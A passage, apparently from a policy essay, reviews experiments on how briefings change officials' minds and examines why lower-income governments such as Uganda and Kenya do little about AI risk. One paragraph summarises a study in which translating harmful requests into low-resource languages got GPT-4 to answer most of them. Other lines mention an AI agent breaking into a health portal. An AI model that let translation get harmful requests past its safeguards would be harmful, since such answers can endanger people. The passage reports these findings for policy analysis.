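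The 2023 statement on extinction risk raises a similar problem, because a parliamentarian who sees only its list of signatories could think that experts agree. The signatories are distinguished, and García Martínez fairly answers people who suspect the company heads of hype by pointing out that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares. But a fair briefing would also mention that other well-informed computer scientists, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and would explain why the advocate disagrees.

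García Martínez also tells advocates to say how certain they are and to admit when a question is outside their expertise. She does not always do this in her own post, where she states as fact that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". The claim that nobody yet knows how to develop it safely is much easier to defend, and is still a strong reason for caution.

Politicians can still act when the people briefing them admit uncertainty. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but that it remained "highly uncertain" about this. He read that qualification aloud to MPs at the same hearing where he announced his cabinet committee. An outside campaigner has less authority than a government institute and may find it harder to hold attention with a hedged claim, but will also have more trouble recovering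 from a mistake.

An overconfident advocate also creates problems for other people. If an MP repeats to constituents the advocate's claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2028 and it doesn't, the MP looks foolish and may refuse the next meeting, even with a group that never made the prediction. An advocate who had put the chance at one in three could return in 2029, explain what had changed and give a new estimate.

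## What experiments show about changing officials' minds

Randomised experiments on officials can measure how much difference a message makes, which ControlAI's record does not show. Few of these experiments deal with AI. In the one large example, researchers emailed American legislators about AI policy, covering subjects such as competition with China and a wrongful arrest but not extreme AI risk. Most of the other evidence on officials concerns taxes, education and similar public programmes.

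### Opening a note and acting on it

Suppose an adviser sends a health minister a note about AI agents that break into hospital networks. If the minister opens it, the note has got her attention. If she then thinks a break-in is more likely than she did before, her belief has changed. If she tells the adviser she would pay for better defences, she has stated an intention, and if her ministry later buys them, it has adopted a policy.

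An official can stop at any of these points, and most studies measure only one or two of them. An email can get many more clicks without changing anyone's mind, and a fully convinced minister may have no money to act.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The AI experiment measured attention. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly sent each office one of six emails. Each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of technological competition or as an ethical problem.

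One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The expert emails offered neutral facts and fact sheets. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links, and who registered for or attended a webinar for legislators about AI.

Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives the figure for stories as 30 per cent. These increases are relative, so if ten offices in every hundred would have responded to the background email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others.

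The emails about ethics did as well with legislators of both parties as the emails about competition. An advocate worried about wrongful arrests therefore had no need to present the issue as part of a race with China.

Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which is encouraging for anyone approaching a government new to the subject. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, so legislatures with fewer staff and shorter sessions, which most need outside information, may be the hardest to reach by email.

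The experiment took place five years ago, before ChatGPT existed. Some clicks may also have come from aides instead of legislators. The finding about parties may be the most out of date. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, notes that early American AI policy looked bipartisan and examines whether that will last.

Evidence from other subjects on whether stories work is mixed. In five randomised trials on substance use, researchers sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to legislators already active on the issue. Adding a personal story may have made lawmakers more likely to notice the message, according to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*. Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg offered politicians different kinds of information to click on. Politicians were most interested in statistics about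 a problem and public opinion, ahead of news stories and what rival parties were doing, as PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click* reports. A note on AI risk could sensibly open with a true story and a statistic, though Schiff and Schiff did not test the two together.

### How far a study moves an official's beliefs

Brazilian mayors were quite willing to learn from research. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. The officials had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could then give some up to learn what a real study had found. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36.

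After seeing a result, the average official moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it. A mayor who had expected a gain of 0.6 standard deviations and read about a gain of 0.3 would have ended up near 0.5. But about 28 per cent of officials did not change their estimate and 15 per cent moved away from the result, although part of this is rounding, because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1.

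The officials gave more weight to larger studies, though less than statistical theory would suggest. One American study had about 38 times as many participants as another but got only about five times the relative weight. The officials gave studies from the United States no more or less weight than studies from Jamaica and Colombia. A mayor in a lower-income country might therefore take an Australian example seriously. The researchers had no comparable Brazilian study, so they could not test whether local evidence would have counted for more.

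Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran similar experiments with 400 people, mostly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank or at their workshops. Only about a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations. At the start, the policymakers expected more from the programmes than the researchers did. They were also more certain of their expectations, although they knew less about the evidence.

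Respondents tended to change their views more when the news about a programme was good. In one analysis, they gave good news 0.17 more weight than bad news, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the new result and 1 means adopting it completely. When the researchers left out people whose answers fell outside that scale, the difference fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Hjort and colleagues found no such difference among the mayors. Bad news may get less weight, but the evidence is too weak to justify an adviser rewriting a warning as good news.

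Respondents also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, which show how precise an estimate is. They took better account of precision when the researchers gave them sample sizes instead. The overall effect of the two biases was modest. In Vivalt and Coville's simulation, someone with both biases who read six studies of a programme would expect it to raise school enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader would expect 4.1.

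In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues showed Danish politicians figures on the performance of public services. The politicians were more likely to misread the figures when these contradicted their existing beliefs about public and private provision. Giving them more evidence made the bias stronger.

The Brazilian experiment found no sign of this bias. One likely reason is that early-childhood programmes do not divide Brazilian mayors the way privatisation divides Danish politicians. AI risk could resemble either subject, depending on the country. More evidence will probably help in a parliament where nobody has taken sides yet, but it could make members of a party more resistant if that party has made light regulation part of its identity.

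### Ten times the benefit for twice the money

The argument for acting on extreme AI risk depends heavily on how many people a catastrophe could kill, but officials seem to respond weakly to scale.

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, described hypothetical programmes to US federal employees and asked for the most they would spend on each from their department's budget. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed the outcome that ultimately mattered. Nobody had to spend anything, so the answers are stated intentions. The sample was 192 people in 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

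The researchers measured elasticity, which is how closely the officials' valuations followed a programme's impact. An elasticity of 1 means that a programme with ten times the impact is worth ten times as much to an official. The actual figure was 0.33. Two simple aids raised it:

| How officials saw the programmes | Elasticity | Value placed on ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
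| With the yearly cost per person worked out | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
| Two similar programmes side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much |
| If value rose in step with impact | 1 | 10 times as much |

At an elasticity of 0.33, an official would value a programme that saves 100,000 lives less than five times as much as one that saves 1,000. Citing a much larger death toll is therefore a poor way to persuade a minister.

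Some of this insensitivity may be deliberate, since an official might reasonably value launching a programme for its own sake, or care who benefits as well as how many. But much of the difficulty must have been the arithmetic, because the calculator changed officials' answers even though every number in it was already on the page.

In a test closer to a real decision, Vivalt and Coville asked 308 people to divide a small sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Those who saw less precise results for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 points more. Even people who underrate uncertainty will apparently fund research to reduce it. An adviser who admits that the evidence on AI incidents is poor may therefore lose some support for an expensive remedy but gain some for collecting reports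 of them.

Officials can also be willing to test a policy they would not yet adopt. *What policymakers want* (2026) describes an experiment in which officials compared two programmes and said which, if either, they would recommend piloting or implementing. A proposal on AI risk could offer the same choice. A minister who would refuse a national reporting law might still agree to trial reporting in a dozen hospitals.

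### From evidence to adopted policy

The strongest evidence that a briefing can change policy also comes from Brazil. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on tax collection. An experienced local instructor explained that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time, gave the size of the effect and showed a sample letter. The mayors took home a short printed summary.

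Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the control group, 32 per cent of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session, which took less than an hour, raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors came, so invitations raised it by about 4 points on average.

The researchers had chosen an unusually easy policy, though, because reminder letters cost little, offend few people and bring in money. The mayors also already trusted the confederation that invited them. The researchers accept that a simple recommendation to send letters might have worked as well, so it is unclear how much the research itself mattered.

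Governments often don't act on good results, even from their own trials. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials in which 30 US cities had tested changes to letters, emails and other messages, for instance to get people to pay overdue bills. The cities had helped design the trials and had already dealt with the legal and political obstacles, but they adopted the tested change in only 27 per cent of cases.

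| Feature of the trial | Share of cities that adopted the change |
|---|---|
| It altered a message the city already sent | 67% |
| It needed a new message | 12% |
| Its benefit was statistically significant | 30% |
| Its result was negative | 25% |
| Its effect was in the largest third | 38% |
| Its effect was in the smallest third | 17% |
| The city's contact person still worked there | 33% |
| The contact person had left | 19% |

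Adoption rates for existing and new messages differed by 55 percentage points, while academics and specialists in such trials had expected a difference of 11 points. Cities were almost as likely to adopt a change that had done harm as one that had clearly worked. They were somewhat more likely to adopt changes with large effects, but with so few trials, that difference could be due to chance.

Nobody randomly decided which trials would use existing messages, so departments that already sent letters may just have been better organised. However, the gap was just as large between trials within the same city, and it held for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. DellaVigna and colleagues think organisational inertia is the main cause. A department that already sends a letter has someone whose job is to send it, and that person only has to change the words. After most trials of new messages,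 the city stopped sending anything.

They also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes. The employees said a key factor was having decision-makers treat a change as a priority, which they ranked ahead of money, staff and training. They put stronger evidence near the bottom. This suggests that advocates for action on AI risk might achieve more by persuading a minister to add AI to an existing inspection than by commissioning better reports, at least in governments that already accept the basic argument.

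### Messages tested on the public

Researchers have tried more vivid ways of making a remote danger feel real, but mostly on the public. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy failure happens to them. In the first of two experiments, with 1,007 Americans, one group used it to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894 participants, the stories were about a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read an expert's story on the same subject, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

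People who wrote about themselves felt closer to the danger than those who read the expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. This means the average writer felt closer to the danger than about 64 per cent of the readers did. But people who felt closer to a danger did not always want much more done about it. Writing raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but support for science funding by only 0.16. The rise for science funding was not statistically significant when compared with unrelated writing.

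The satellite result may not carry over from the public to officials deciding about AI risk, even though AI risk is also technical and unfamiliar to most people. The participants, like those in Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, did not have to give anything up, whereas a minister may have to make trade-offs and defend her choice to her party.

The writing exercise changed policy attitudes more among participants who knew little about science funding. It had almost no effect on those who already knew something about it. A technology minister who has sat through a dozen AI briefings would probably respond like the more knowledgeable participants, while a backbencher who knows AI only from chatbots might respond more like those who knew little.

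Officials resemble the public more closely in how they read numbers. Toma and Bell also ran their experiment on 500 members of the public and found an elasticity of 0.21, not far below the officials' 0.33. The aids helped both groups by similar amounts. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between their professionals and people they recruited online. Advice on presenting figures is therefore more likely to carry over from the public to officials than advice on making people care.

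Koçak and colleagues did not test any messages, but their analysis of podcast guests suggests that a note to an official should spell out its causal claims. Guests stated more than 90 per cent of their factual claims openly but left about a third of their causal claims unsaid, even though much of their disagreement about existential risk is about causes. An official who reads that AI agents are getting better at hacking, and that hospitals are therefore in danger, has to guess the steps in between and may guess wrongly or reject a step the writer never defended.

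### The same briefing note, written twice

The two notes below are for a health minister and describe the same trial in the same country. Everything in them is invented except the Australian breach.

The first is bad, in ways that are common:

> **Artificial intelligence: risks and opportunities**
>
> Leading experts warn that AI could endanger millions of lives, and AI agents have already escaped human control. In our pilot, 12.9% of cyber incidents (95% confidence interval 4–30%) were AI-related. A 60-page annex reviews the literature. The ministry should treat AI risk as a strategic priority, open a dedicated reporting office and take part in international discussions.

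The second asks for less and gives the minister more to work with:

> We recommend adding two questions about AI to the form our hospitals use to report cyber incidents, and we need your decision by 12 March. In June 2026 an AI company's agent broke into a data portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. The direct effects were minor, but the government did not hear about it until September. We could miss a similar break-in because our form does not ask about AI. If several hospitals reported the same kind of attack, we could warn the others. Twelve hospitals tried the questions for six months. They reported 31 incidents and suspected AI in four, which is too few to estimate a national rate. Adding the questions would cost $2,000 a year and cover 40 hospitals, or $50 each. A separate reporting office would cost $300,000 a year and cover the 40 hospitals and 200 other public bodies,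 or $1,250 each. If you agree to add the questions, the head of the incident desk would send out the attached form on 1 April and report to you in October. The form would help us notice break-ins, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe caused by more advanced AI, and experts disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is.

Most of the changes have some support in the research:

| Change | Evidence | What the researchers studied | Outcome |
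|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a real case | Schiff and Schiff | Emails about AI policy | Attention |
| Gives the number of incidents instead of a confidence interval | Vivalt and Coville | Mainly development programmes | Belief |
| Drops the 60-page annex | Baekgaard and colleagues | Danish public services | Belief |
| Explains how reporting would help | Koçak and colleagues | Podcast arguments about AI | None |
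| Compares two options and gives the cost per body | Toma and Bell | Hypothetical US programmes | Stated intention |
| Attaches a form that is ready to send | Hjort and colleagues | Tax reminder letters | Adopted policy |
| Alters an existing form and names who will send it | DellaVigna and colleagues | Messages from US cities | Adopted policy |

Only the advice to open with a real case comes from an experiment on officials and AI, and that experiment measured clicks and webinar attendance. The advice on explaining the steps also comes from research on AI, but from an analysis of what podcast guests said. All the evidence on beliefs, spending and adoption comes from research on other topics.

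The comparison table is the advice most likely to carry over to AI, because officials probably find it as hard to compare costs in their heads for AI as for schools. The attached form is less certain to help, because the Brazilian mayors got a sample letter, research findings and a printed summary together, and nobody knows which of them mattered. The case for leaving out the annex is the weakest, because the Danish result concerned a politically divisive subject, and a minister with no strong views on AI might find a long annex useful, or at least harmless.

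The last two sentences of the better note are there for honesty, and none of these experiments shows that they make the note more persuasive. An adviser could make the note more gripping by asking the minister to imagine her own mother in a hospital that an AI agent had shut down. The As-If Machine experiments suggest that this might make the danger feel closer, but the danger would be no more likely, and the minister could fairly object if she later learned how weak the evidence was.

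The request in the better note is also very small. Researchers who want to measure adoption tend to choose cheap, simple policies because they expect governments to adopt some of them. Their results therefore favour small requests and don't show an adviser how to win a new safety institute or support for an international agreement. An advocate who followed this evidence too closely would spend years on minor changes, such as improving forms.

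Experiments on larger AI proposals are possible. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), by the political scientist Adam Zelizer, tests how legislators respond to policy research on real proposals. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes briefing about 75 members of a southern US state legislature, each on four bills picked at random from a set of 16. A campaign could include two AI bills in a similar set, one that adds a question to a form and one that creates a new agency. For each bill, it could then compare the votes of legislators who were briefed on it with the votes of those who weren't. Every legislator would get a briefing on something, so the campaign would not be comparing people who accept meetings with people who refuse them.

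## What stops lower-income governments from acting

Some governments would act on AI risk but lack the money, staff or access to the technology. Others could free the resources but would rather use them for something else. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because neither has an official in charge of AI risk or a budget for it. A good argument may change an unwilling minister's mind, but a minister who lacks the resources may already agree and need an engineer instead.

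Low concern about AI risk and a lack of expertise can also cause each other. A government that thinks the risk is minor has no reason to train anyone in it, and then has nobody who could tell the minister if that view is wrong.

### Money that ministers can actually move

In poor countries, salaries, pensions and interest on debt use up much of the government's revenue before ministers make any choices. UN Trade and Development reported in 2025 that 3.4 billion people lived in countries that spent more on interest than on health or education. The remaining money has to fund clinics, schools and flood defences, which often have the backing of unions, MPs and donors. An official who wants money for AI risk has to propose cutting something else. The people affected by the cut will complain at once, but nobody will notice if the money prevents a cyberattack.

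This explains why poor governments don't build AI safety institutes, but not why they have nobody working on AI risk at all. Uganda, a low-income country of more than 45 million people, launched a national data strategy in October 2026 that should cost 1,662.6 billion shillings (a little under half a billion dollars) over five years, according to allAfrica's *Why ICT Ministry Launched Uganda's National Data Strategy 2026-2031*. Employing an AI risk specialist at $50,000 a year would add about 0.05 per cent to that cost.

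The figure is an estimate, and the government still has to find the money. *Uganda Launches Five-Year Data Strategy as Groundwork for National AI Plan* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which helped with the strategy, warned that such a document "does not implement itself". The government also has good reason to spend on data first, because it has verifiable figures for only 36 per cent of the indicators in its own development plan.

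### Skills and pay in Uganda

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance surveyed ten public bodies and two companies to assess the country's readiness for AI (*Uganda national AI landscape assessment*, ITU, 2025). The sample is small, and the national IT authority and the communications regulator did not take part. Those two probably know more about technology than most of those surveyed, so the results may make Uganda look less ready than it is.

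Lack of skills accounted for 48 per cent of the barriers to AI that respondents named, and lack of infrastructure and limited funding accounted for 19 per cent each. Six in ten organisations had no posts for people with AI skills, and nearly two-thirds were doing no AI training.

Respondents also said that funding salaries was a major difficulty in keeping AI specialists. Someone who can test an AI model can also work for a bank, a telephone company or a foreign employer who hires remotely. A ministry usually has to pay by grade, so it may be unable to match those offers even when it has the money. If it trains a specialist who then leaves, it also loses the money it spent on training, which makes the next course harder to justify. These responses are evidence that retention is difficult, but ITU did not count how many specialists had left.

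Few officials can manage an AI project, so the government gives many projects to private companies or runs them with international organisations. It may then have to rely on a system's seller to explain what could go wrong with it.

### A ministry whose job is to promote AI

Uganda's ICT ministry leads on AI policy, while the IT authority, NITA-U, runs the national data centre and writes the government's information security rules. Uganda has no AI law, so regulators rely heavily on the data protection act of 2019, as Nalubwama (2026) reported in *Govt to launch National AI Strategy this year*. In April, officials aimed to finish a national AI strategy by June, according to a summary of a Daily Monitor report (2026). By October, they were promising it before the end of the year.

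Nalubwama reported that Julian Rweju, a director at Uganda's IT authority, NITA-U, said at a government expo that "regulation usually comes late" and that the authority was encouraging each sector to write its own rules in the meantime. The Bank of Uganda has already done so for finance. This is a sensible way to avoid waiting for national regulation, but it leaves nobody responsible for a risk that crosses sectors or starts abroad.

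A technology ministry has another reason to neglect AI risk. Its officials succeed when people use more technology, so they often see safeguards as delays. Uganda set up a task force on new technologies in 2018 with seven goals, including productivity, jobs, smart cities and national security, but none was to reduce harm from AI. Rweju also said the government uses AI and citizens' national IDs to track what they look up on its websites, so that it can tailor services to them. She presented this as a benefit, though a privacy regulator might have discussed the dangers first.

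The ministry does take some harms seriously. Akasula reports in *NITA-U rolls out new plan to protect Uganda from cyber threats* that in July its minister launched an update to the 2014 security framework and asked every public body to assess its defences regularly. Britain also put its AI safety institute in a department that promotes technology, but the institute has its own staff to study risk. The choice of ministry probably matters most when nobody inside it is assigned to study risk.

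### What counts as risk in Uganda's assessment

Eleven of the 12 organisations in the Ugandan survey planned to introduce AI soon, but none had a framework for managing its risks, an auditing standard or a plan for responding to an incident. Four in five had no way of dealing with biased algorithms. Other countries are also adopting AI before they have such safeguards. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments to examine what readiness means once adoption is already under way, though it warns that the countries are not a representative sample.

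The Ugandan assessment ends with 11 recommendations, each with a priority:

| Priority | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| High | Public awareness; skills; policy and law; links between industry and universities; a list of AI projects and data sources; contracts for local suppliers |
| Medium | Data systems; infrastructure; research; funding |
| Low | The AI risk management framework |

Some work on risk did get a high priority, because the recommendation on policy and law also covers privacy, security and bias. But the lowest-priority recommendation includes the incident response plan that every organisation lacked. It would also have each public body appoint an AI officer who reports to the ministry at least twice a year, which would come close to making someone responsible for AI risk.

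The framework mainly concerns faults in AI systems that Ugandan organisations use themselves. Officials using it rate an event's likelihood and severity, each from 1 to 5. The highest severity, "catastrophic", covers events such as an accident that affects a community and causes a death, or the loss of a critical service for more than a week. The scale has no higher level for harm to the whole country.

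If officials multiply the two ratings, as a scale that runs to 25 implies, a very unlikely catastrophe scores 5, the same as a trivial fault that happens most of the time. An official could follow the framework without ever having to consider an engineered virus or another country's AI agent.

### Advice from abroad

A ministry with few specialists gets much of its analysis from outside organizations, and they usually choose the question. ITU, UNESCO and UNDP have all helped Uganda with AI or data. UNESCO assessed the country's readiness for AI, and officials and others reviewed the assessment in May, according to the ICT ministry's *Government of Uganda and UNESCO Validate Uganda's AI Readiness Report* (2026). Readiness assessments are designed to find what keeps a country from using AI, on the assumption that it should. The World Bank likewise urges developing countries to act quickly so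 that they don't miss AI's benefits.

Other governments and foreign organisations have commercial interests too. On 1 April the ICT ministry signed an agreement with a foundation from Hangzhou in China. Two weeks later the US ambassador told an audience in Kampala that Uganda should choose "market-oriented" policies, and mentioned American financing for partnerships with US companies (Popp, 2026, *Ambassador William W. Popp's Remarks in Ai Event With Dr. Vivek Mohindra*). He also spoke of protecting consumers, but he was there to find business for American companies.

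This evidence doesn't prove that outsiders pushed AI risk off Uganda's agenda. The project with ITU included a risk framework from the start, and the result draws on American, European and international standards. Without foreign help, the assessment might have covered risk even less. The stronger criticism is that outsiders bring their own definition of risk, and a ministry without its own specialist will find it hard to notice what they have left out.

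### Six countries, not six teams

An incident response team works out what attackers have done to a computer network, shuts them out and warns others. According to the World Bank, six low-income countries have a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the main international association. A country can also have a team that has not joined the forum. The UN's technology envoy was citing the World Bank figure when he said that low-income countries have only six teams and high-income countries have 500, as Head Topics reported.

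The gap is still very large when measured per country. There are more than 80 high-income economies, so their 500 teams average about six each. Only six of the 25 or so low-income countries have even one team in the forum, though the World Bank took that figure from a 2024 publication and more countries may have joined since. World Bank experts similarly estimate that only 20 per cent of low-income countries have a fully functional team, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*.

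A government without such a team may not find out that someone has attacked it. Its officials then have no record of incidents to show the finance minister, so they struggle to get money for a team. AI makes the delay more dangerous. The World Bank says AI can cut the time it takes to find an unknown software flaw and write code to exploit it from days to a few minutes. In 2026, researchers at Amazon discovered that hackers had used widely available AI tools to get through 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. A government with no team would probably have to rely on a foreign company to tell it about such a breach.

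### Models that a ministry cannot test

When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in July, its staff could switch off the model's cyber safeguards. An official in Kampala can use a public model like any other customer, but she learns little that way about what the model could do without its safeguards, and nothing about models that companies have not released. If she asks her minister to restrict a product, the company will know far more about it than she does.

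Companies choose which governments get early access to their closed models, and Uganda has little to bargain with. A bigger budget would not guarantee the ministry this access, but money would help it run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Graphics processors, which AI models usually need, made up 14 per cent of the hardware that organisations in the Ugandan survey reported, compared with 52 per cent for standard servers. The ministry could rent computing power abroad instead.

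### Weaker safeguards outside English

AI developers train and test their models mostly in a few widely used languages. *IrokoBench* (Adelani et al., 2024) tested models in 17 African languages, including Luganda, and found that they did much worse in these languages than in English or French.

Safeguards can also be weaker in languages other than English. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues gave the model 520 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 per cent of them in English, but to 53 per cent when they were translated into Zulu. Trying Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani as well raised the share to 79 per cent. GPT-4 is old and developers have had three years to fix the problem, so these percentages don't describe current models, but they show that a good result in English can be a poor guide to other languages.

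A government can't safely rely on a foreign safety test that covered only English, and it may have nobody who can repeat the test in a local language such as Luganda. Criminals have less trouble working in local languages. The World Bank notes that they can already use AI to write convincing phishing messages in them, and a fraudster needs only a few of those messages to succeed.

### Missing from the room

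In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven major initiatives on AI governance outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of them. Most of the 118 were in the Global South.

Most of these countries were absent because they had not been invited. The G7 and the G20 restrict their membership, and the British government chose whom to invite to Bletchley. Governments outside such meetings have no vote, and their officials don't meet the people who run the tests or get a deadline to prepare for. These governments later receive definitions and reporting rules that suit other countries' institutions.

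The UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 to all countries, and 111 that had never joined an AI discussion took part. That count must exclude the General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024. Uganda sent a junior minister, who said that developing countries should help shape the rules, according to *Uganda Calls for AI Governance to Be Shaped with Developing Countries* (2026), by Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance.

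The turnout is good evidence that many governments had been excluded and were not simply indifferent. It is weaker evidence of commitment, because most countries already have diplomats in Geneva and attending took little effort.

### Elections, and the case of Kenya

Politicians get little credit for preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Ministers also leave their posts. The minister who introduced Uganda's assessment in 2025 had left by July 2026, although the ministry's top civil servant was still there. Rich countries have the same problems, so these alone can't explain why poorer ones do less. But a rich country is more likely to have permanent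 staff who keep working on a risk that ministers ignore.

Kenya has more of this capacity than Uganda. It is a lower-middle-income country with an independent data protection commissioner and a national AI strategy, and its standards bureau has drafted a code of practice for AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and in 2024 became a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. If a lack of capacity were the main obstacle, Kenya should be well ahead of Uganda in acting on AI risk.

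In April 2026 the Kenyan Senate began considering a bill that would have created an AI commissioner with power to investigate complaints, impose penalties and make companies change their algorithms. The commissioner would also have kept a public register of high-risk systems, according to *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes*. The bill would have made a specific official legally responsible for addressing AI risk.

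The bill's best-known provisions dealt with deepfakes, a more immediate problem with Kenya voting in 2027. Anyone who made a harmful one could have faced two years in prison and a fine of 5 million shillings (about $39,000). The bill classified systems as high-risk according to where people used them, such as in health or finance. Like Uganda's framework, it was poorly suited to dealing with a dangerous model that nobody in the country had chosen to use.

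The bill also conflicted with the work of the ICT ministry, which was already consulting on a national AI policy when a single senator introduced the bill. Orembo (2026) warned in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* that the bill could get ahead of the policy it ought to follow. In October the Senate's ICT committee rejected it, partly from fear that its penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The committee wants a national policy first (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Whitehead also mentions a High Court deadline of 13 May 2027, which may push politicians to act sooner.

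Kenya's main obstacle is disagreement about what to do first. A ministry, a senator, a committee, several regulators and a court are all working on AI. When a country adds people who can act, it also increases the number who can object.

### Which obstacles an argument can remove

Persuasion can remove some of these obstacles and only reduce others:

| Obstacle | What persuasion could change | What would remain |
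|---|---|---|
| Tight budgets | Whether a small measure gets money | Low revenue and high debt |
| Few specialists | Whether the ministry creates a post | Better pay elsewhere |
| AI in a technology ministry | Who is responsible for risk | Very little |
| Advice from abroad | What the ministry asks advisers to study | The need for advisers |
| No access to models | Very little at home | The developer's consent |
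| Weak safeguards in local languages | Whether contracts require local tests | Scarce data and few testers |
| Short horizons | Which measures suit this term of office | Elections |
| Closed forums | Whether to attend the open ones | Invitations to the others |

Responsibility for risk and the instructions to advisers are the easiest to change, since a minister can settle both without a new budget. Uganda's minister could raise the risk framework from low to high priority in an afternoon, or ask UNDP to include AI systems built abroad in its next study. Carrying out the framework would take longer.

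The people who can give lower-income governments access to AI models and places in closed forums mostly live in other countries. A briefing in London or San Francisco might get Uganda into a developer's testing programme, but even a good one in Kampala will not. Campaigners who assume that every inactive government is unconvinced will spend their time on the wrong officials.

### Whether "lack of capacity" hides a choice

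Some people may object that outsiders say "lack of capacity" when they really mean that they dislike a government's decision. On this view, lower-income governments understand AI risk well enough and have sensibly put schools and electricity first, so it would be condescending to offer them training courses until they agree.

Uganda's record partly supports this. The ministry received a draft risk framework from a project partly funded by international money, but the assessment it produced with ITU still ranked the framework last. A reasonable minister could defend that ranking, because few Ugandan organisations had much AI to manage in 2024 and 60 per cent of survey responses rated its impact as low. Kenya's Senate committee also made a deliberate decision, since it considered a specific bill and had reasons for rejecting it.

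But a government can only put a risk second if it has compared it with something else. Uganda's assessment compared the risks of the government's own AI systems with its need for skills, data and laws, so the objection is fair for those risks. It did not make the same comparison for a break-in by a foreign company's agent or for a wider catastrophe, because its framework had no category for them. There is no sign that anyone has made a decision about those risks that others should respect.

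A government may fail to act on AI risk because it chooses not to or because it lacks the staff to consider the question. Proposing a small measure, such as naming one AI officer, can help to show which. If a minister hears the case, has someone who could do the job and still says no, that is a preference, and outsiders should accept it or bring a better argument. If nobody in the ministry has time to read the case, the minister has not made a decision.

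Even free help is an imperfect test, because it takes up the time of the same few people. If the six-person ministry turns down a free workshop on loss of control, its staff may be busy fixing a hospital network that went down that morning.

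## How risk assessments reach ministries without technical staff

A ministry that has no time for a workshop can still act on AI risk if someone else does the technical work and sends it something it can use. In February 2025 the head of Australia's Home Affairs department considered a threat and risk analysis of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, then ordered government bodies to remove it from their devices. The main concern was the data it collected and who could demand to see it. The government bodies did not have to examine the language model themselves, which few of them could have done.

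By then, people had studied the product and explained the danger in terms an administrator could use. The explanation had reached an official with the authority to act, and she could do so by changing the government's security framework. Australia has its own agencies to study products and explain their dangers, but a poorer government usually has to get both the research and the explanation from abroad.

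### Where warnings get lost

AI developers keep to themselves much of what a government would want to know. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in July that AI companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Testing a model on its own can also miss dangers that appear only when a customer connects it to tools and real users, so the panel wants evaluators to test the whole system.

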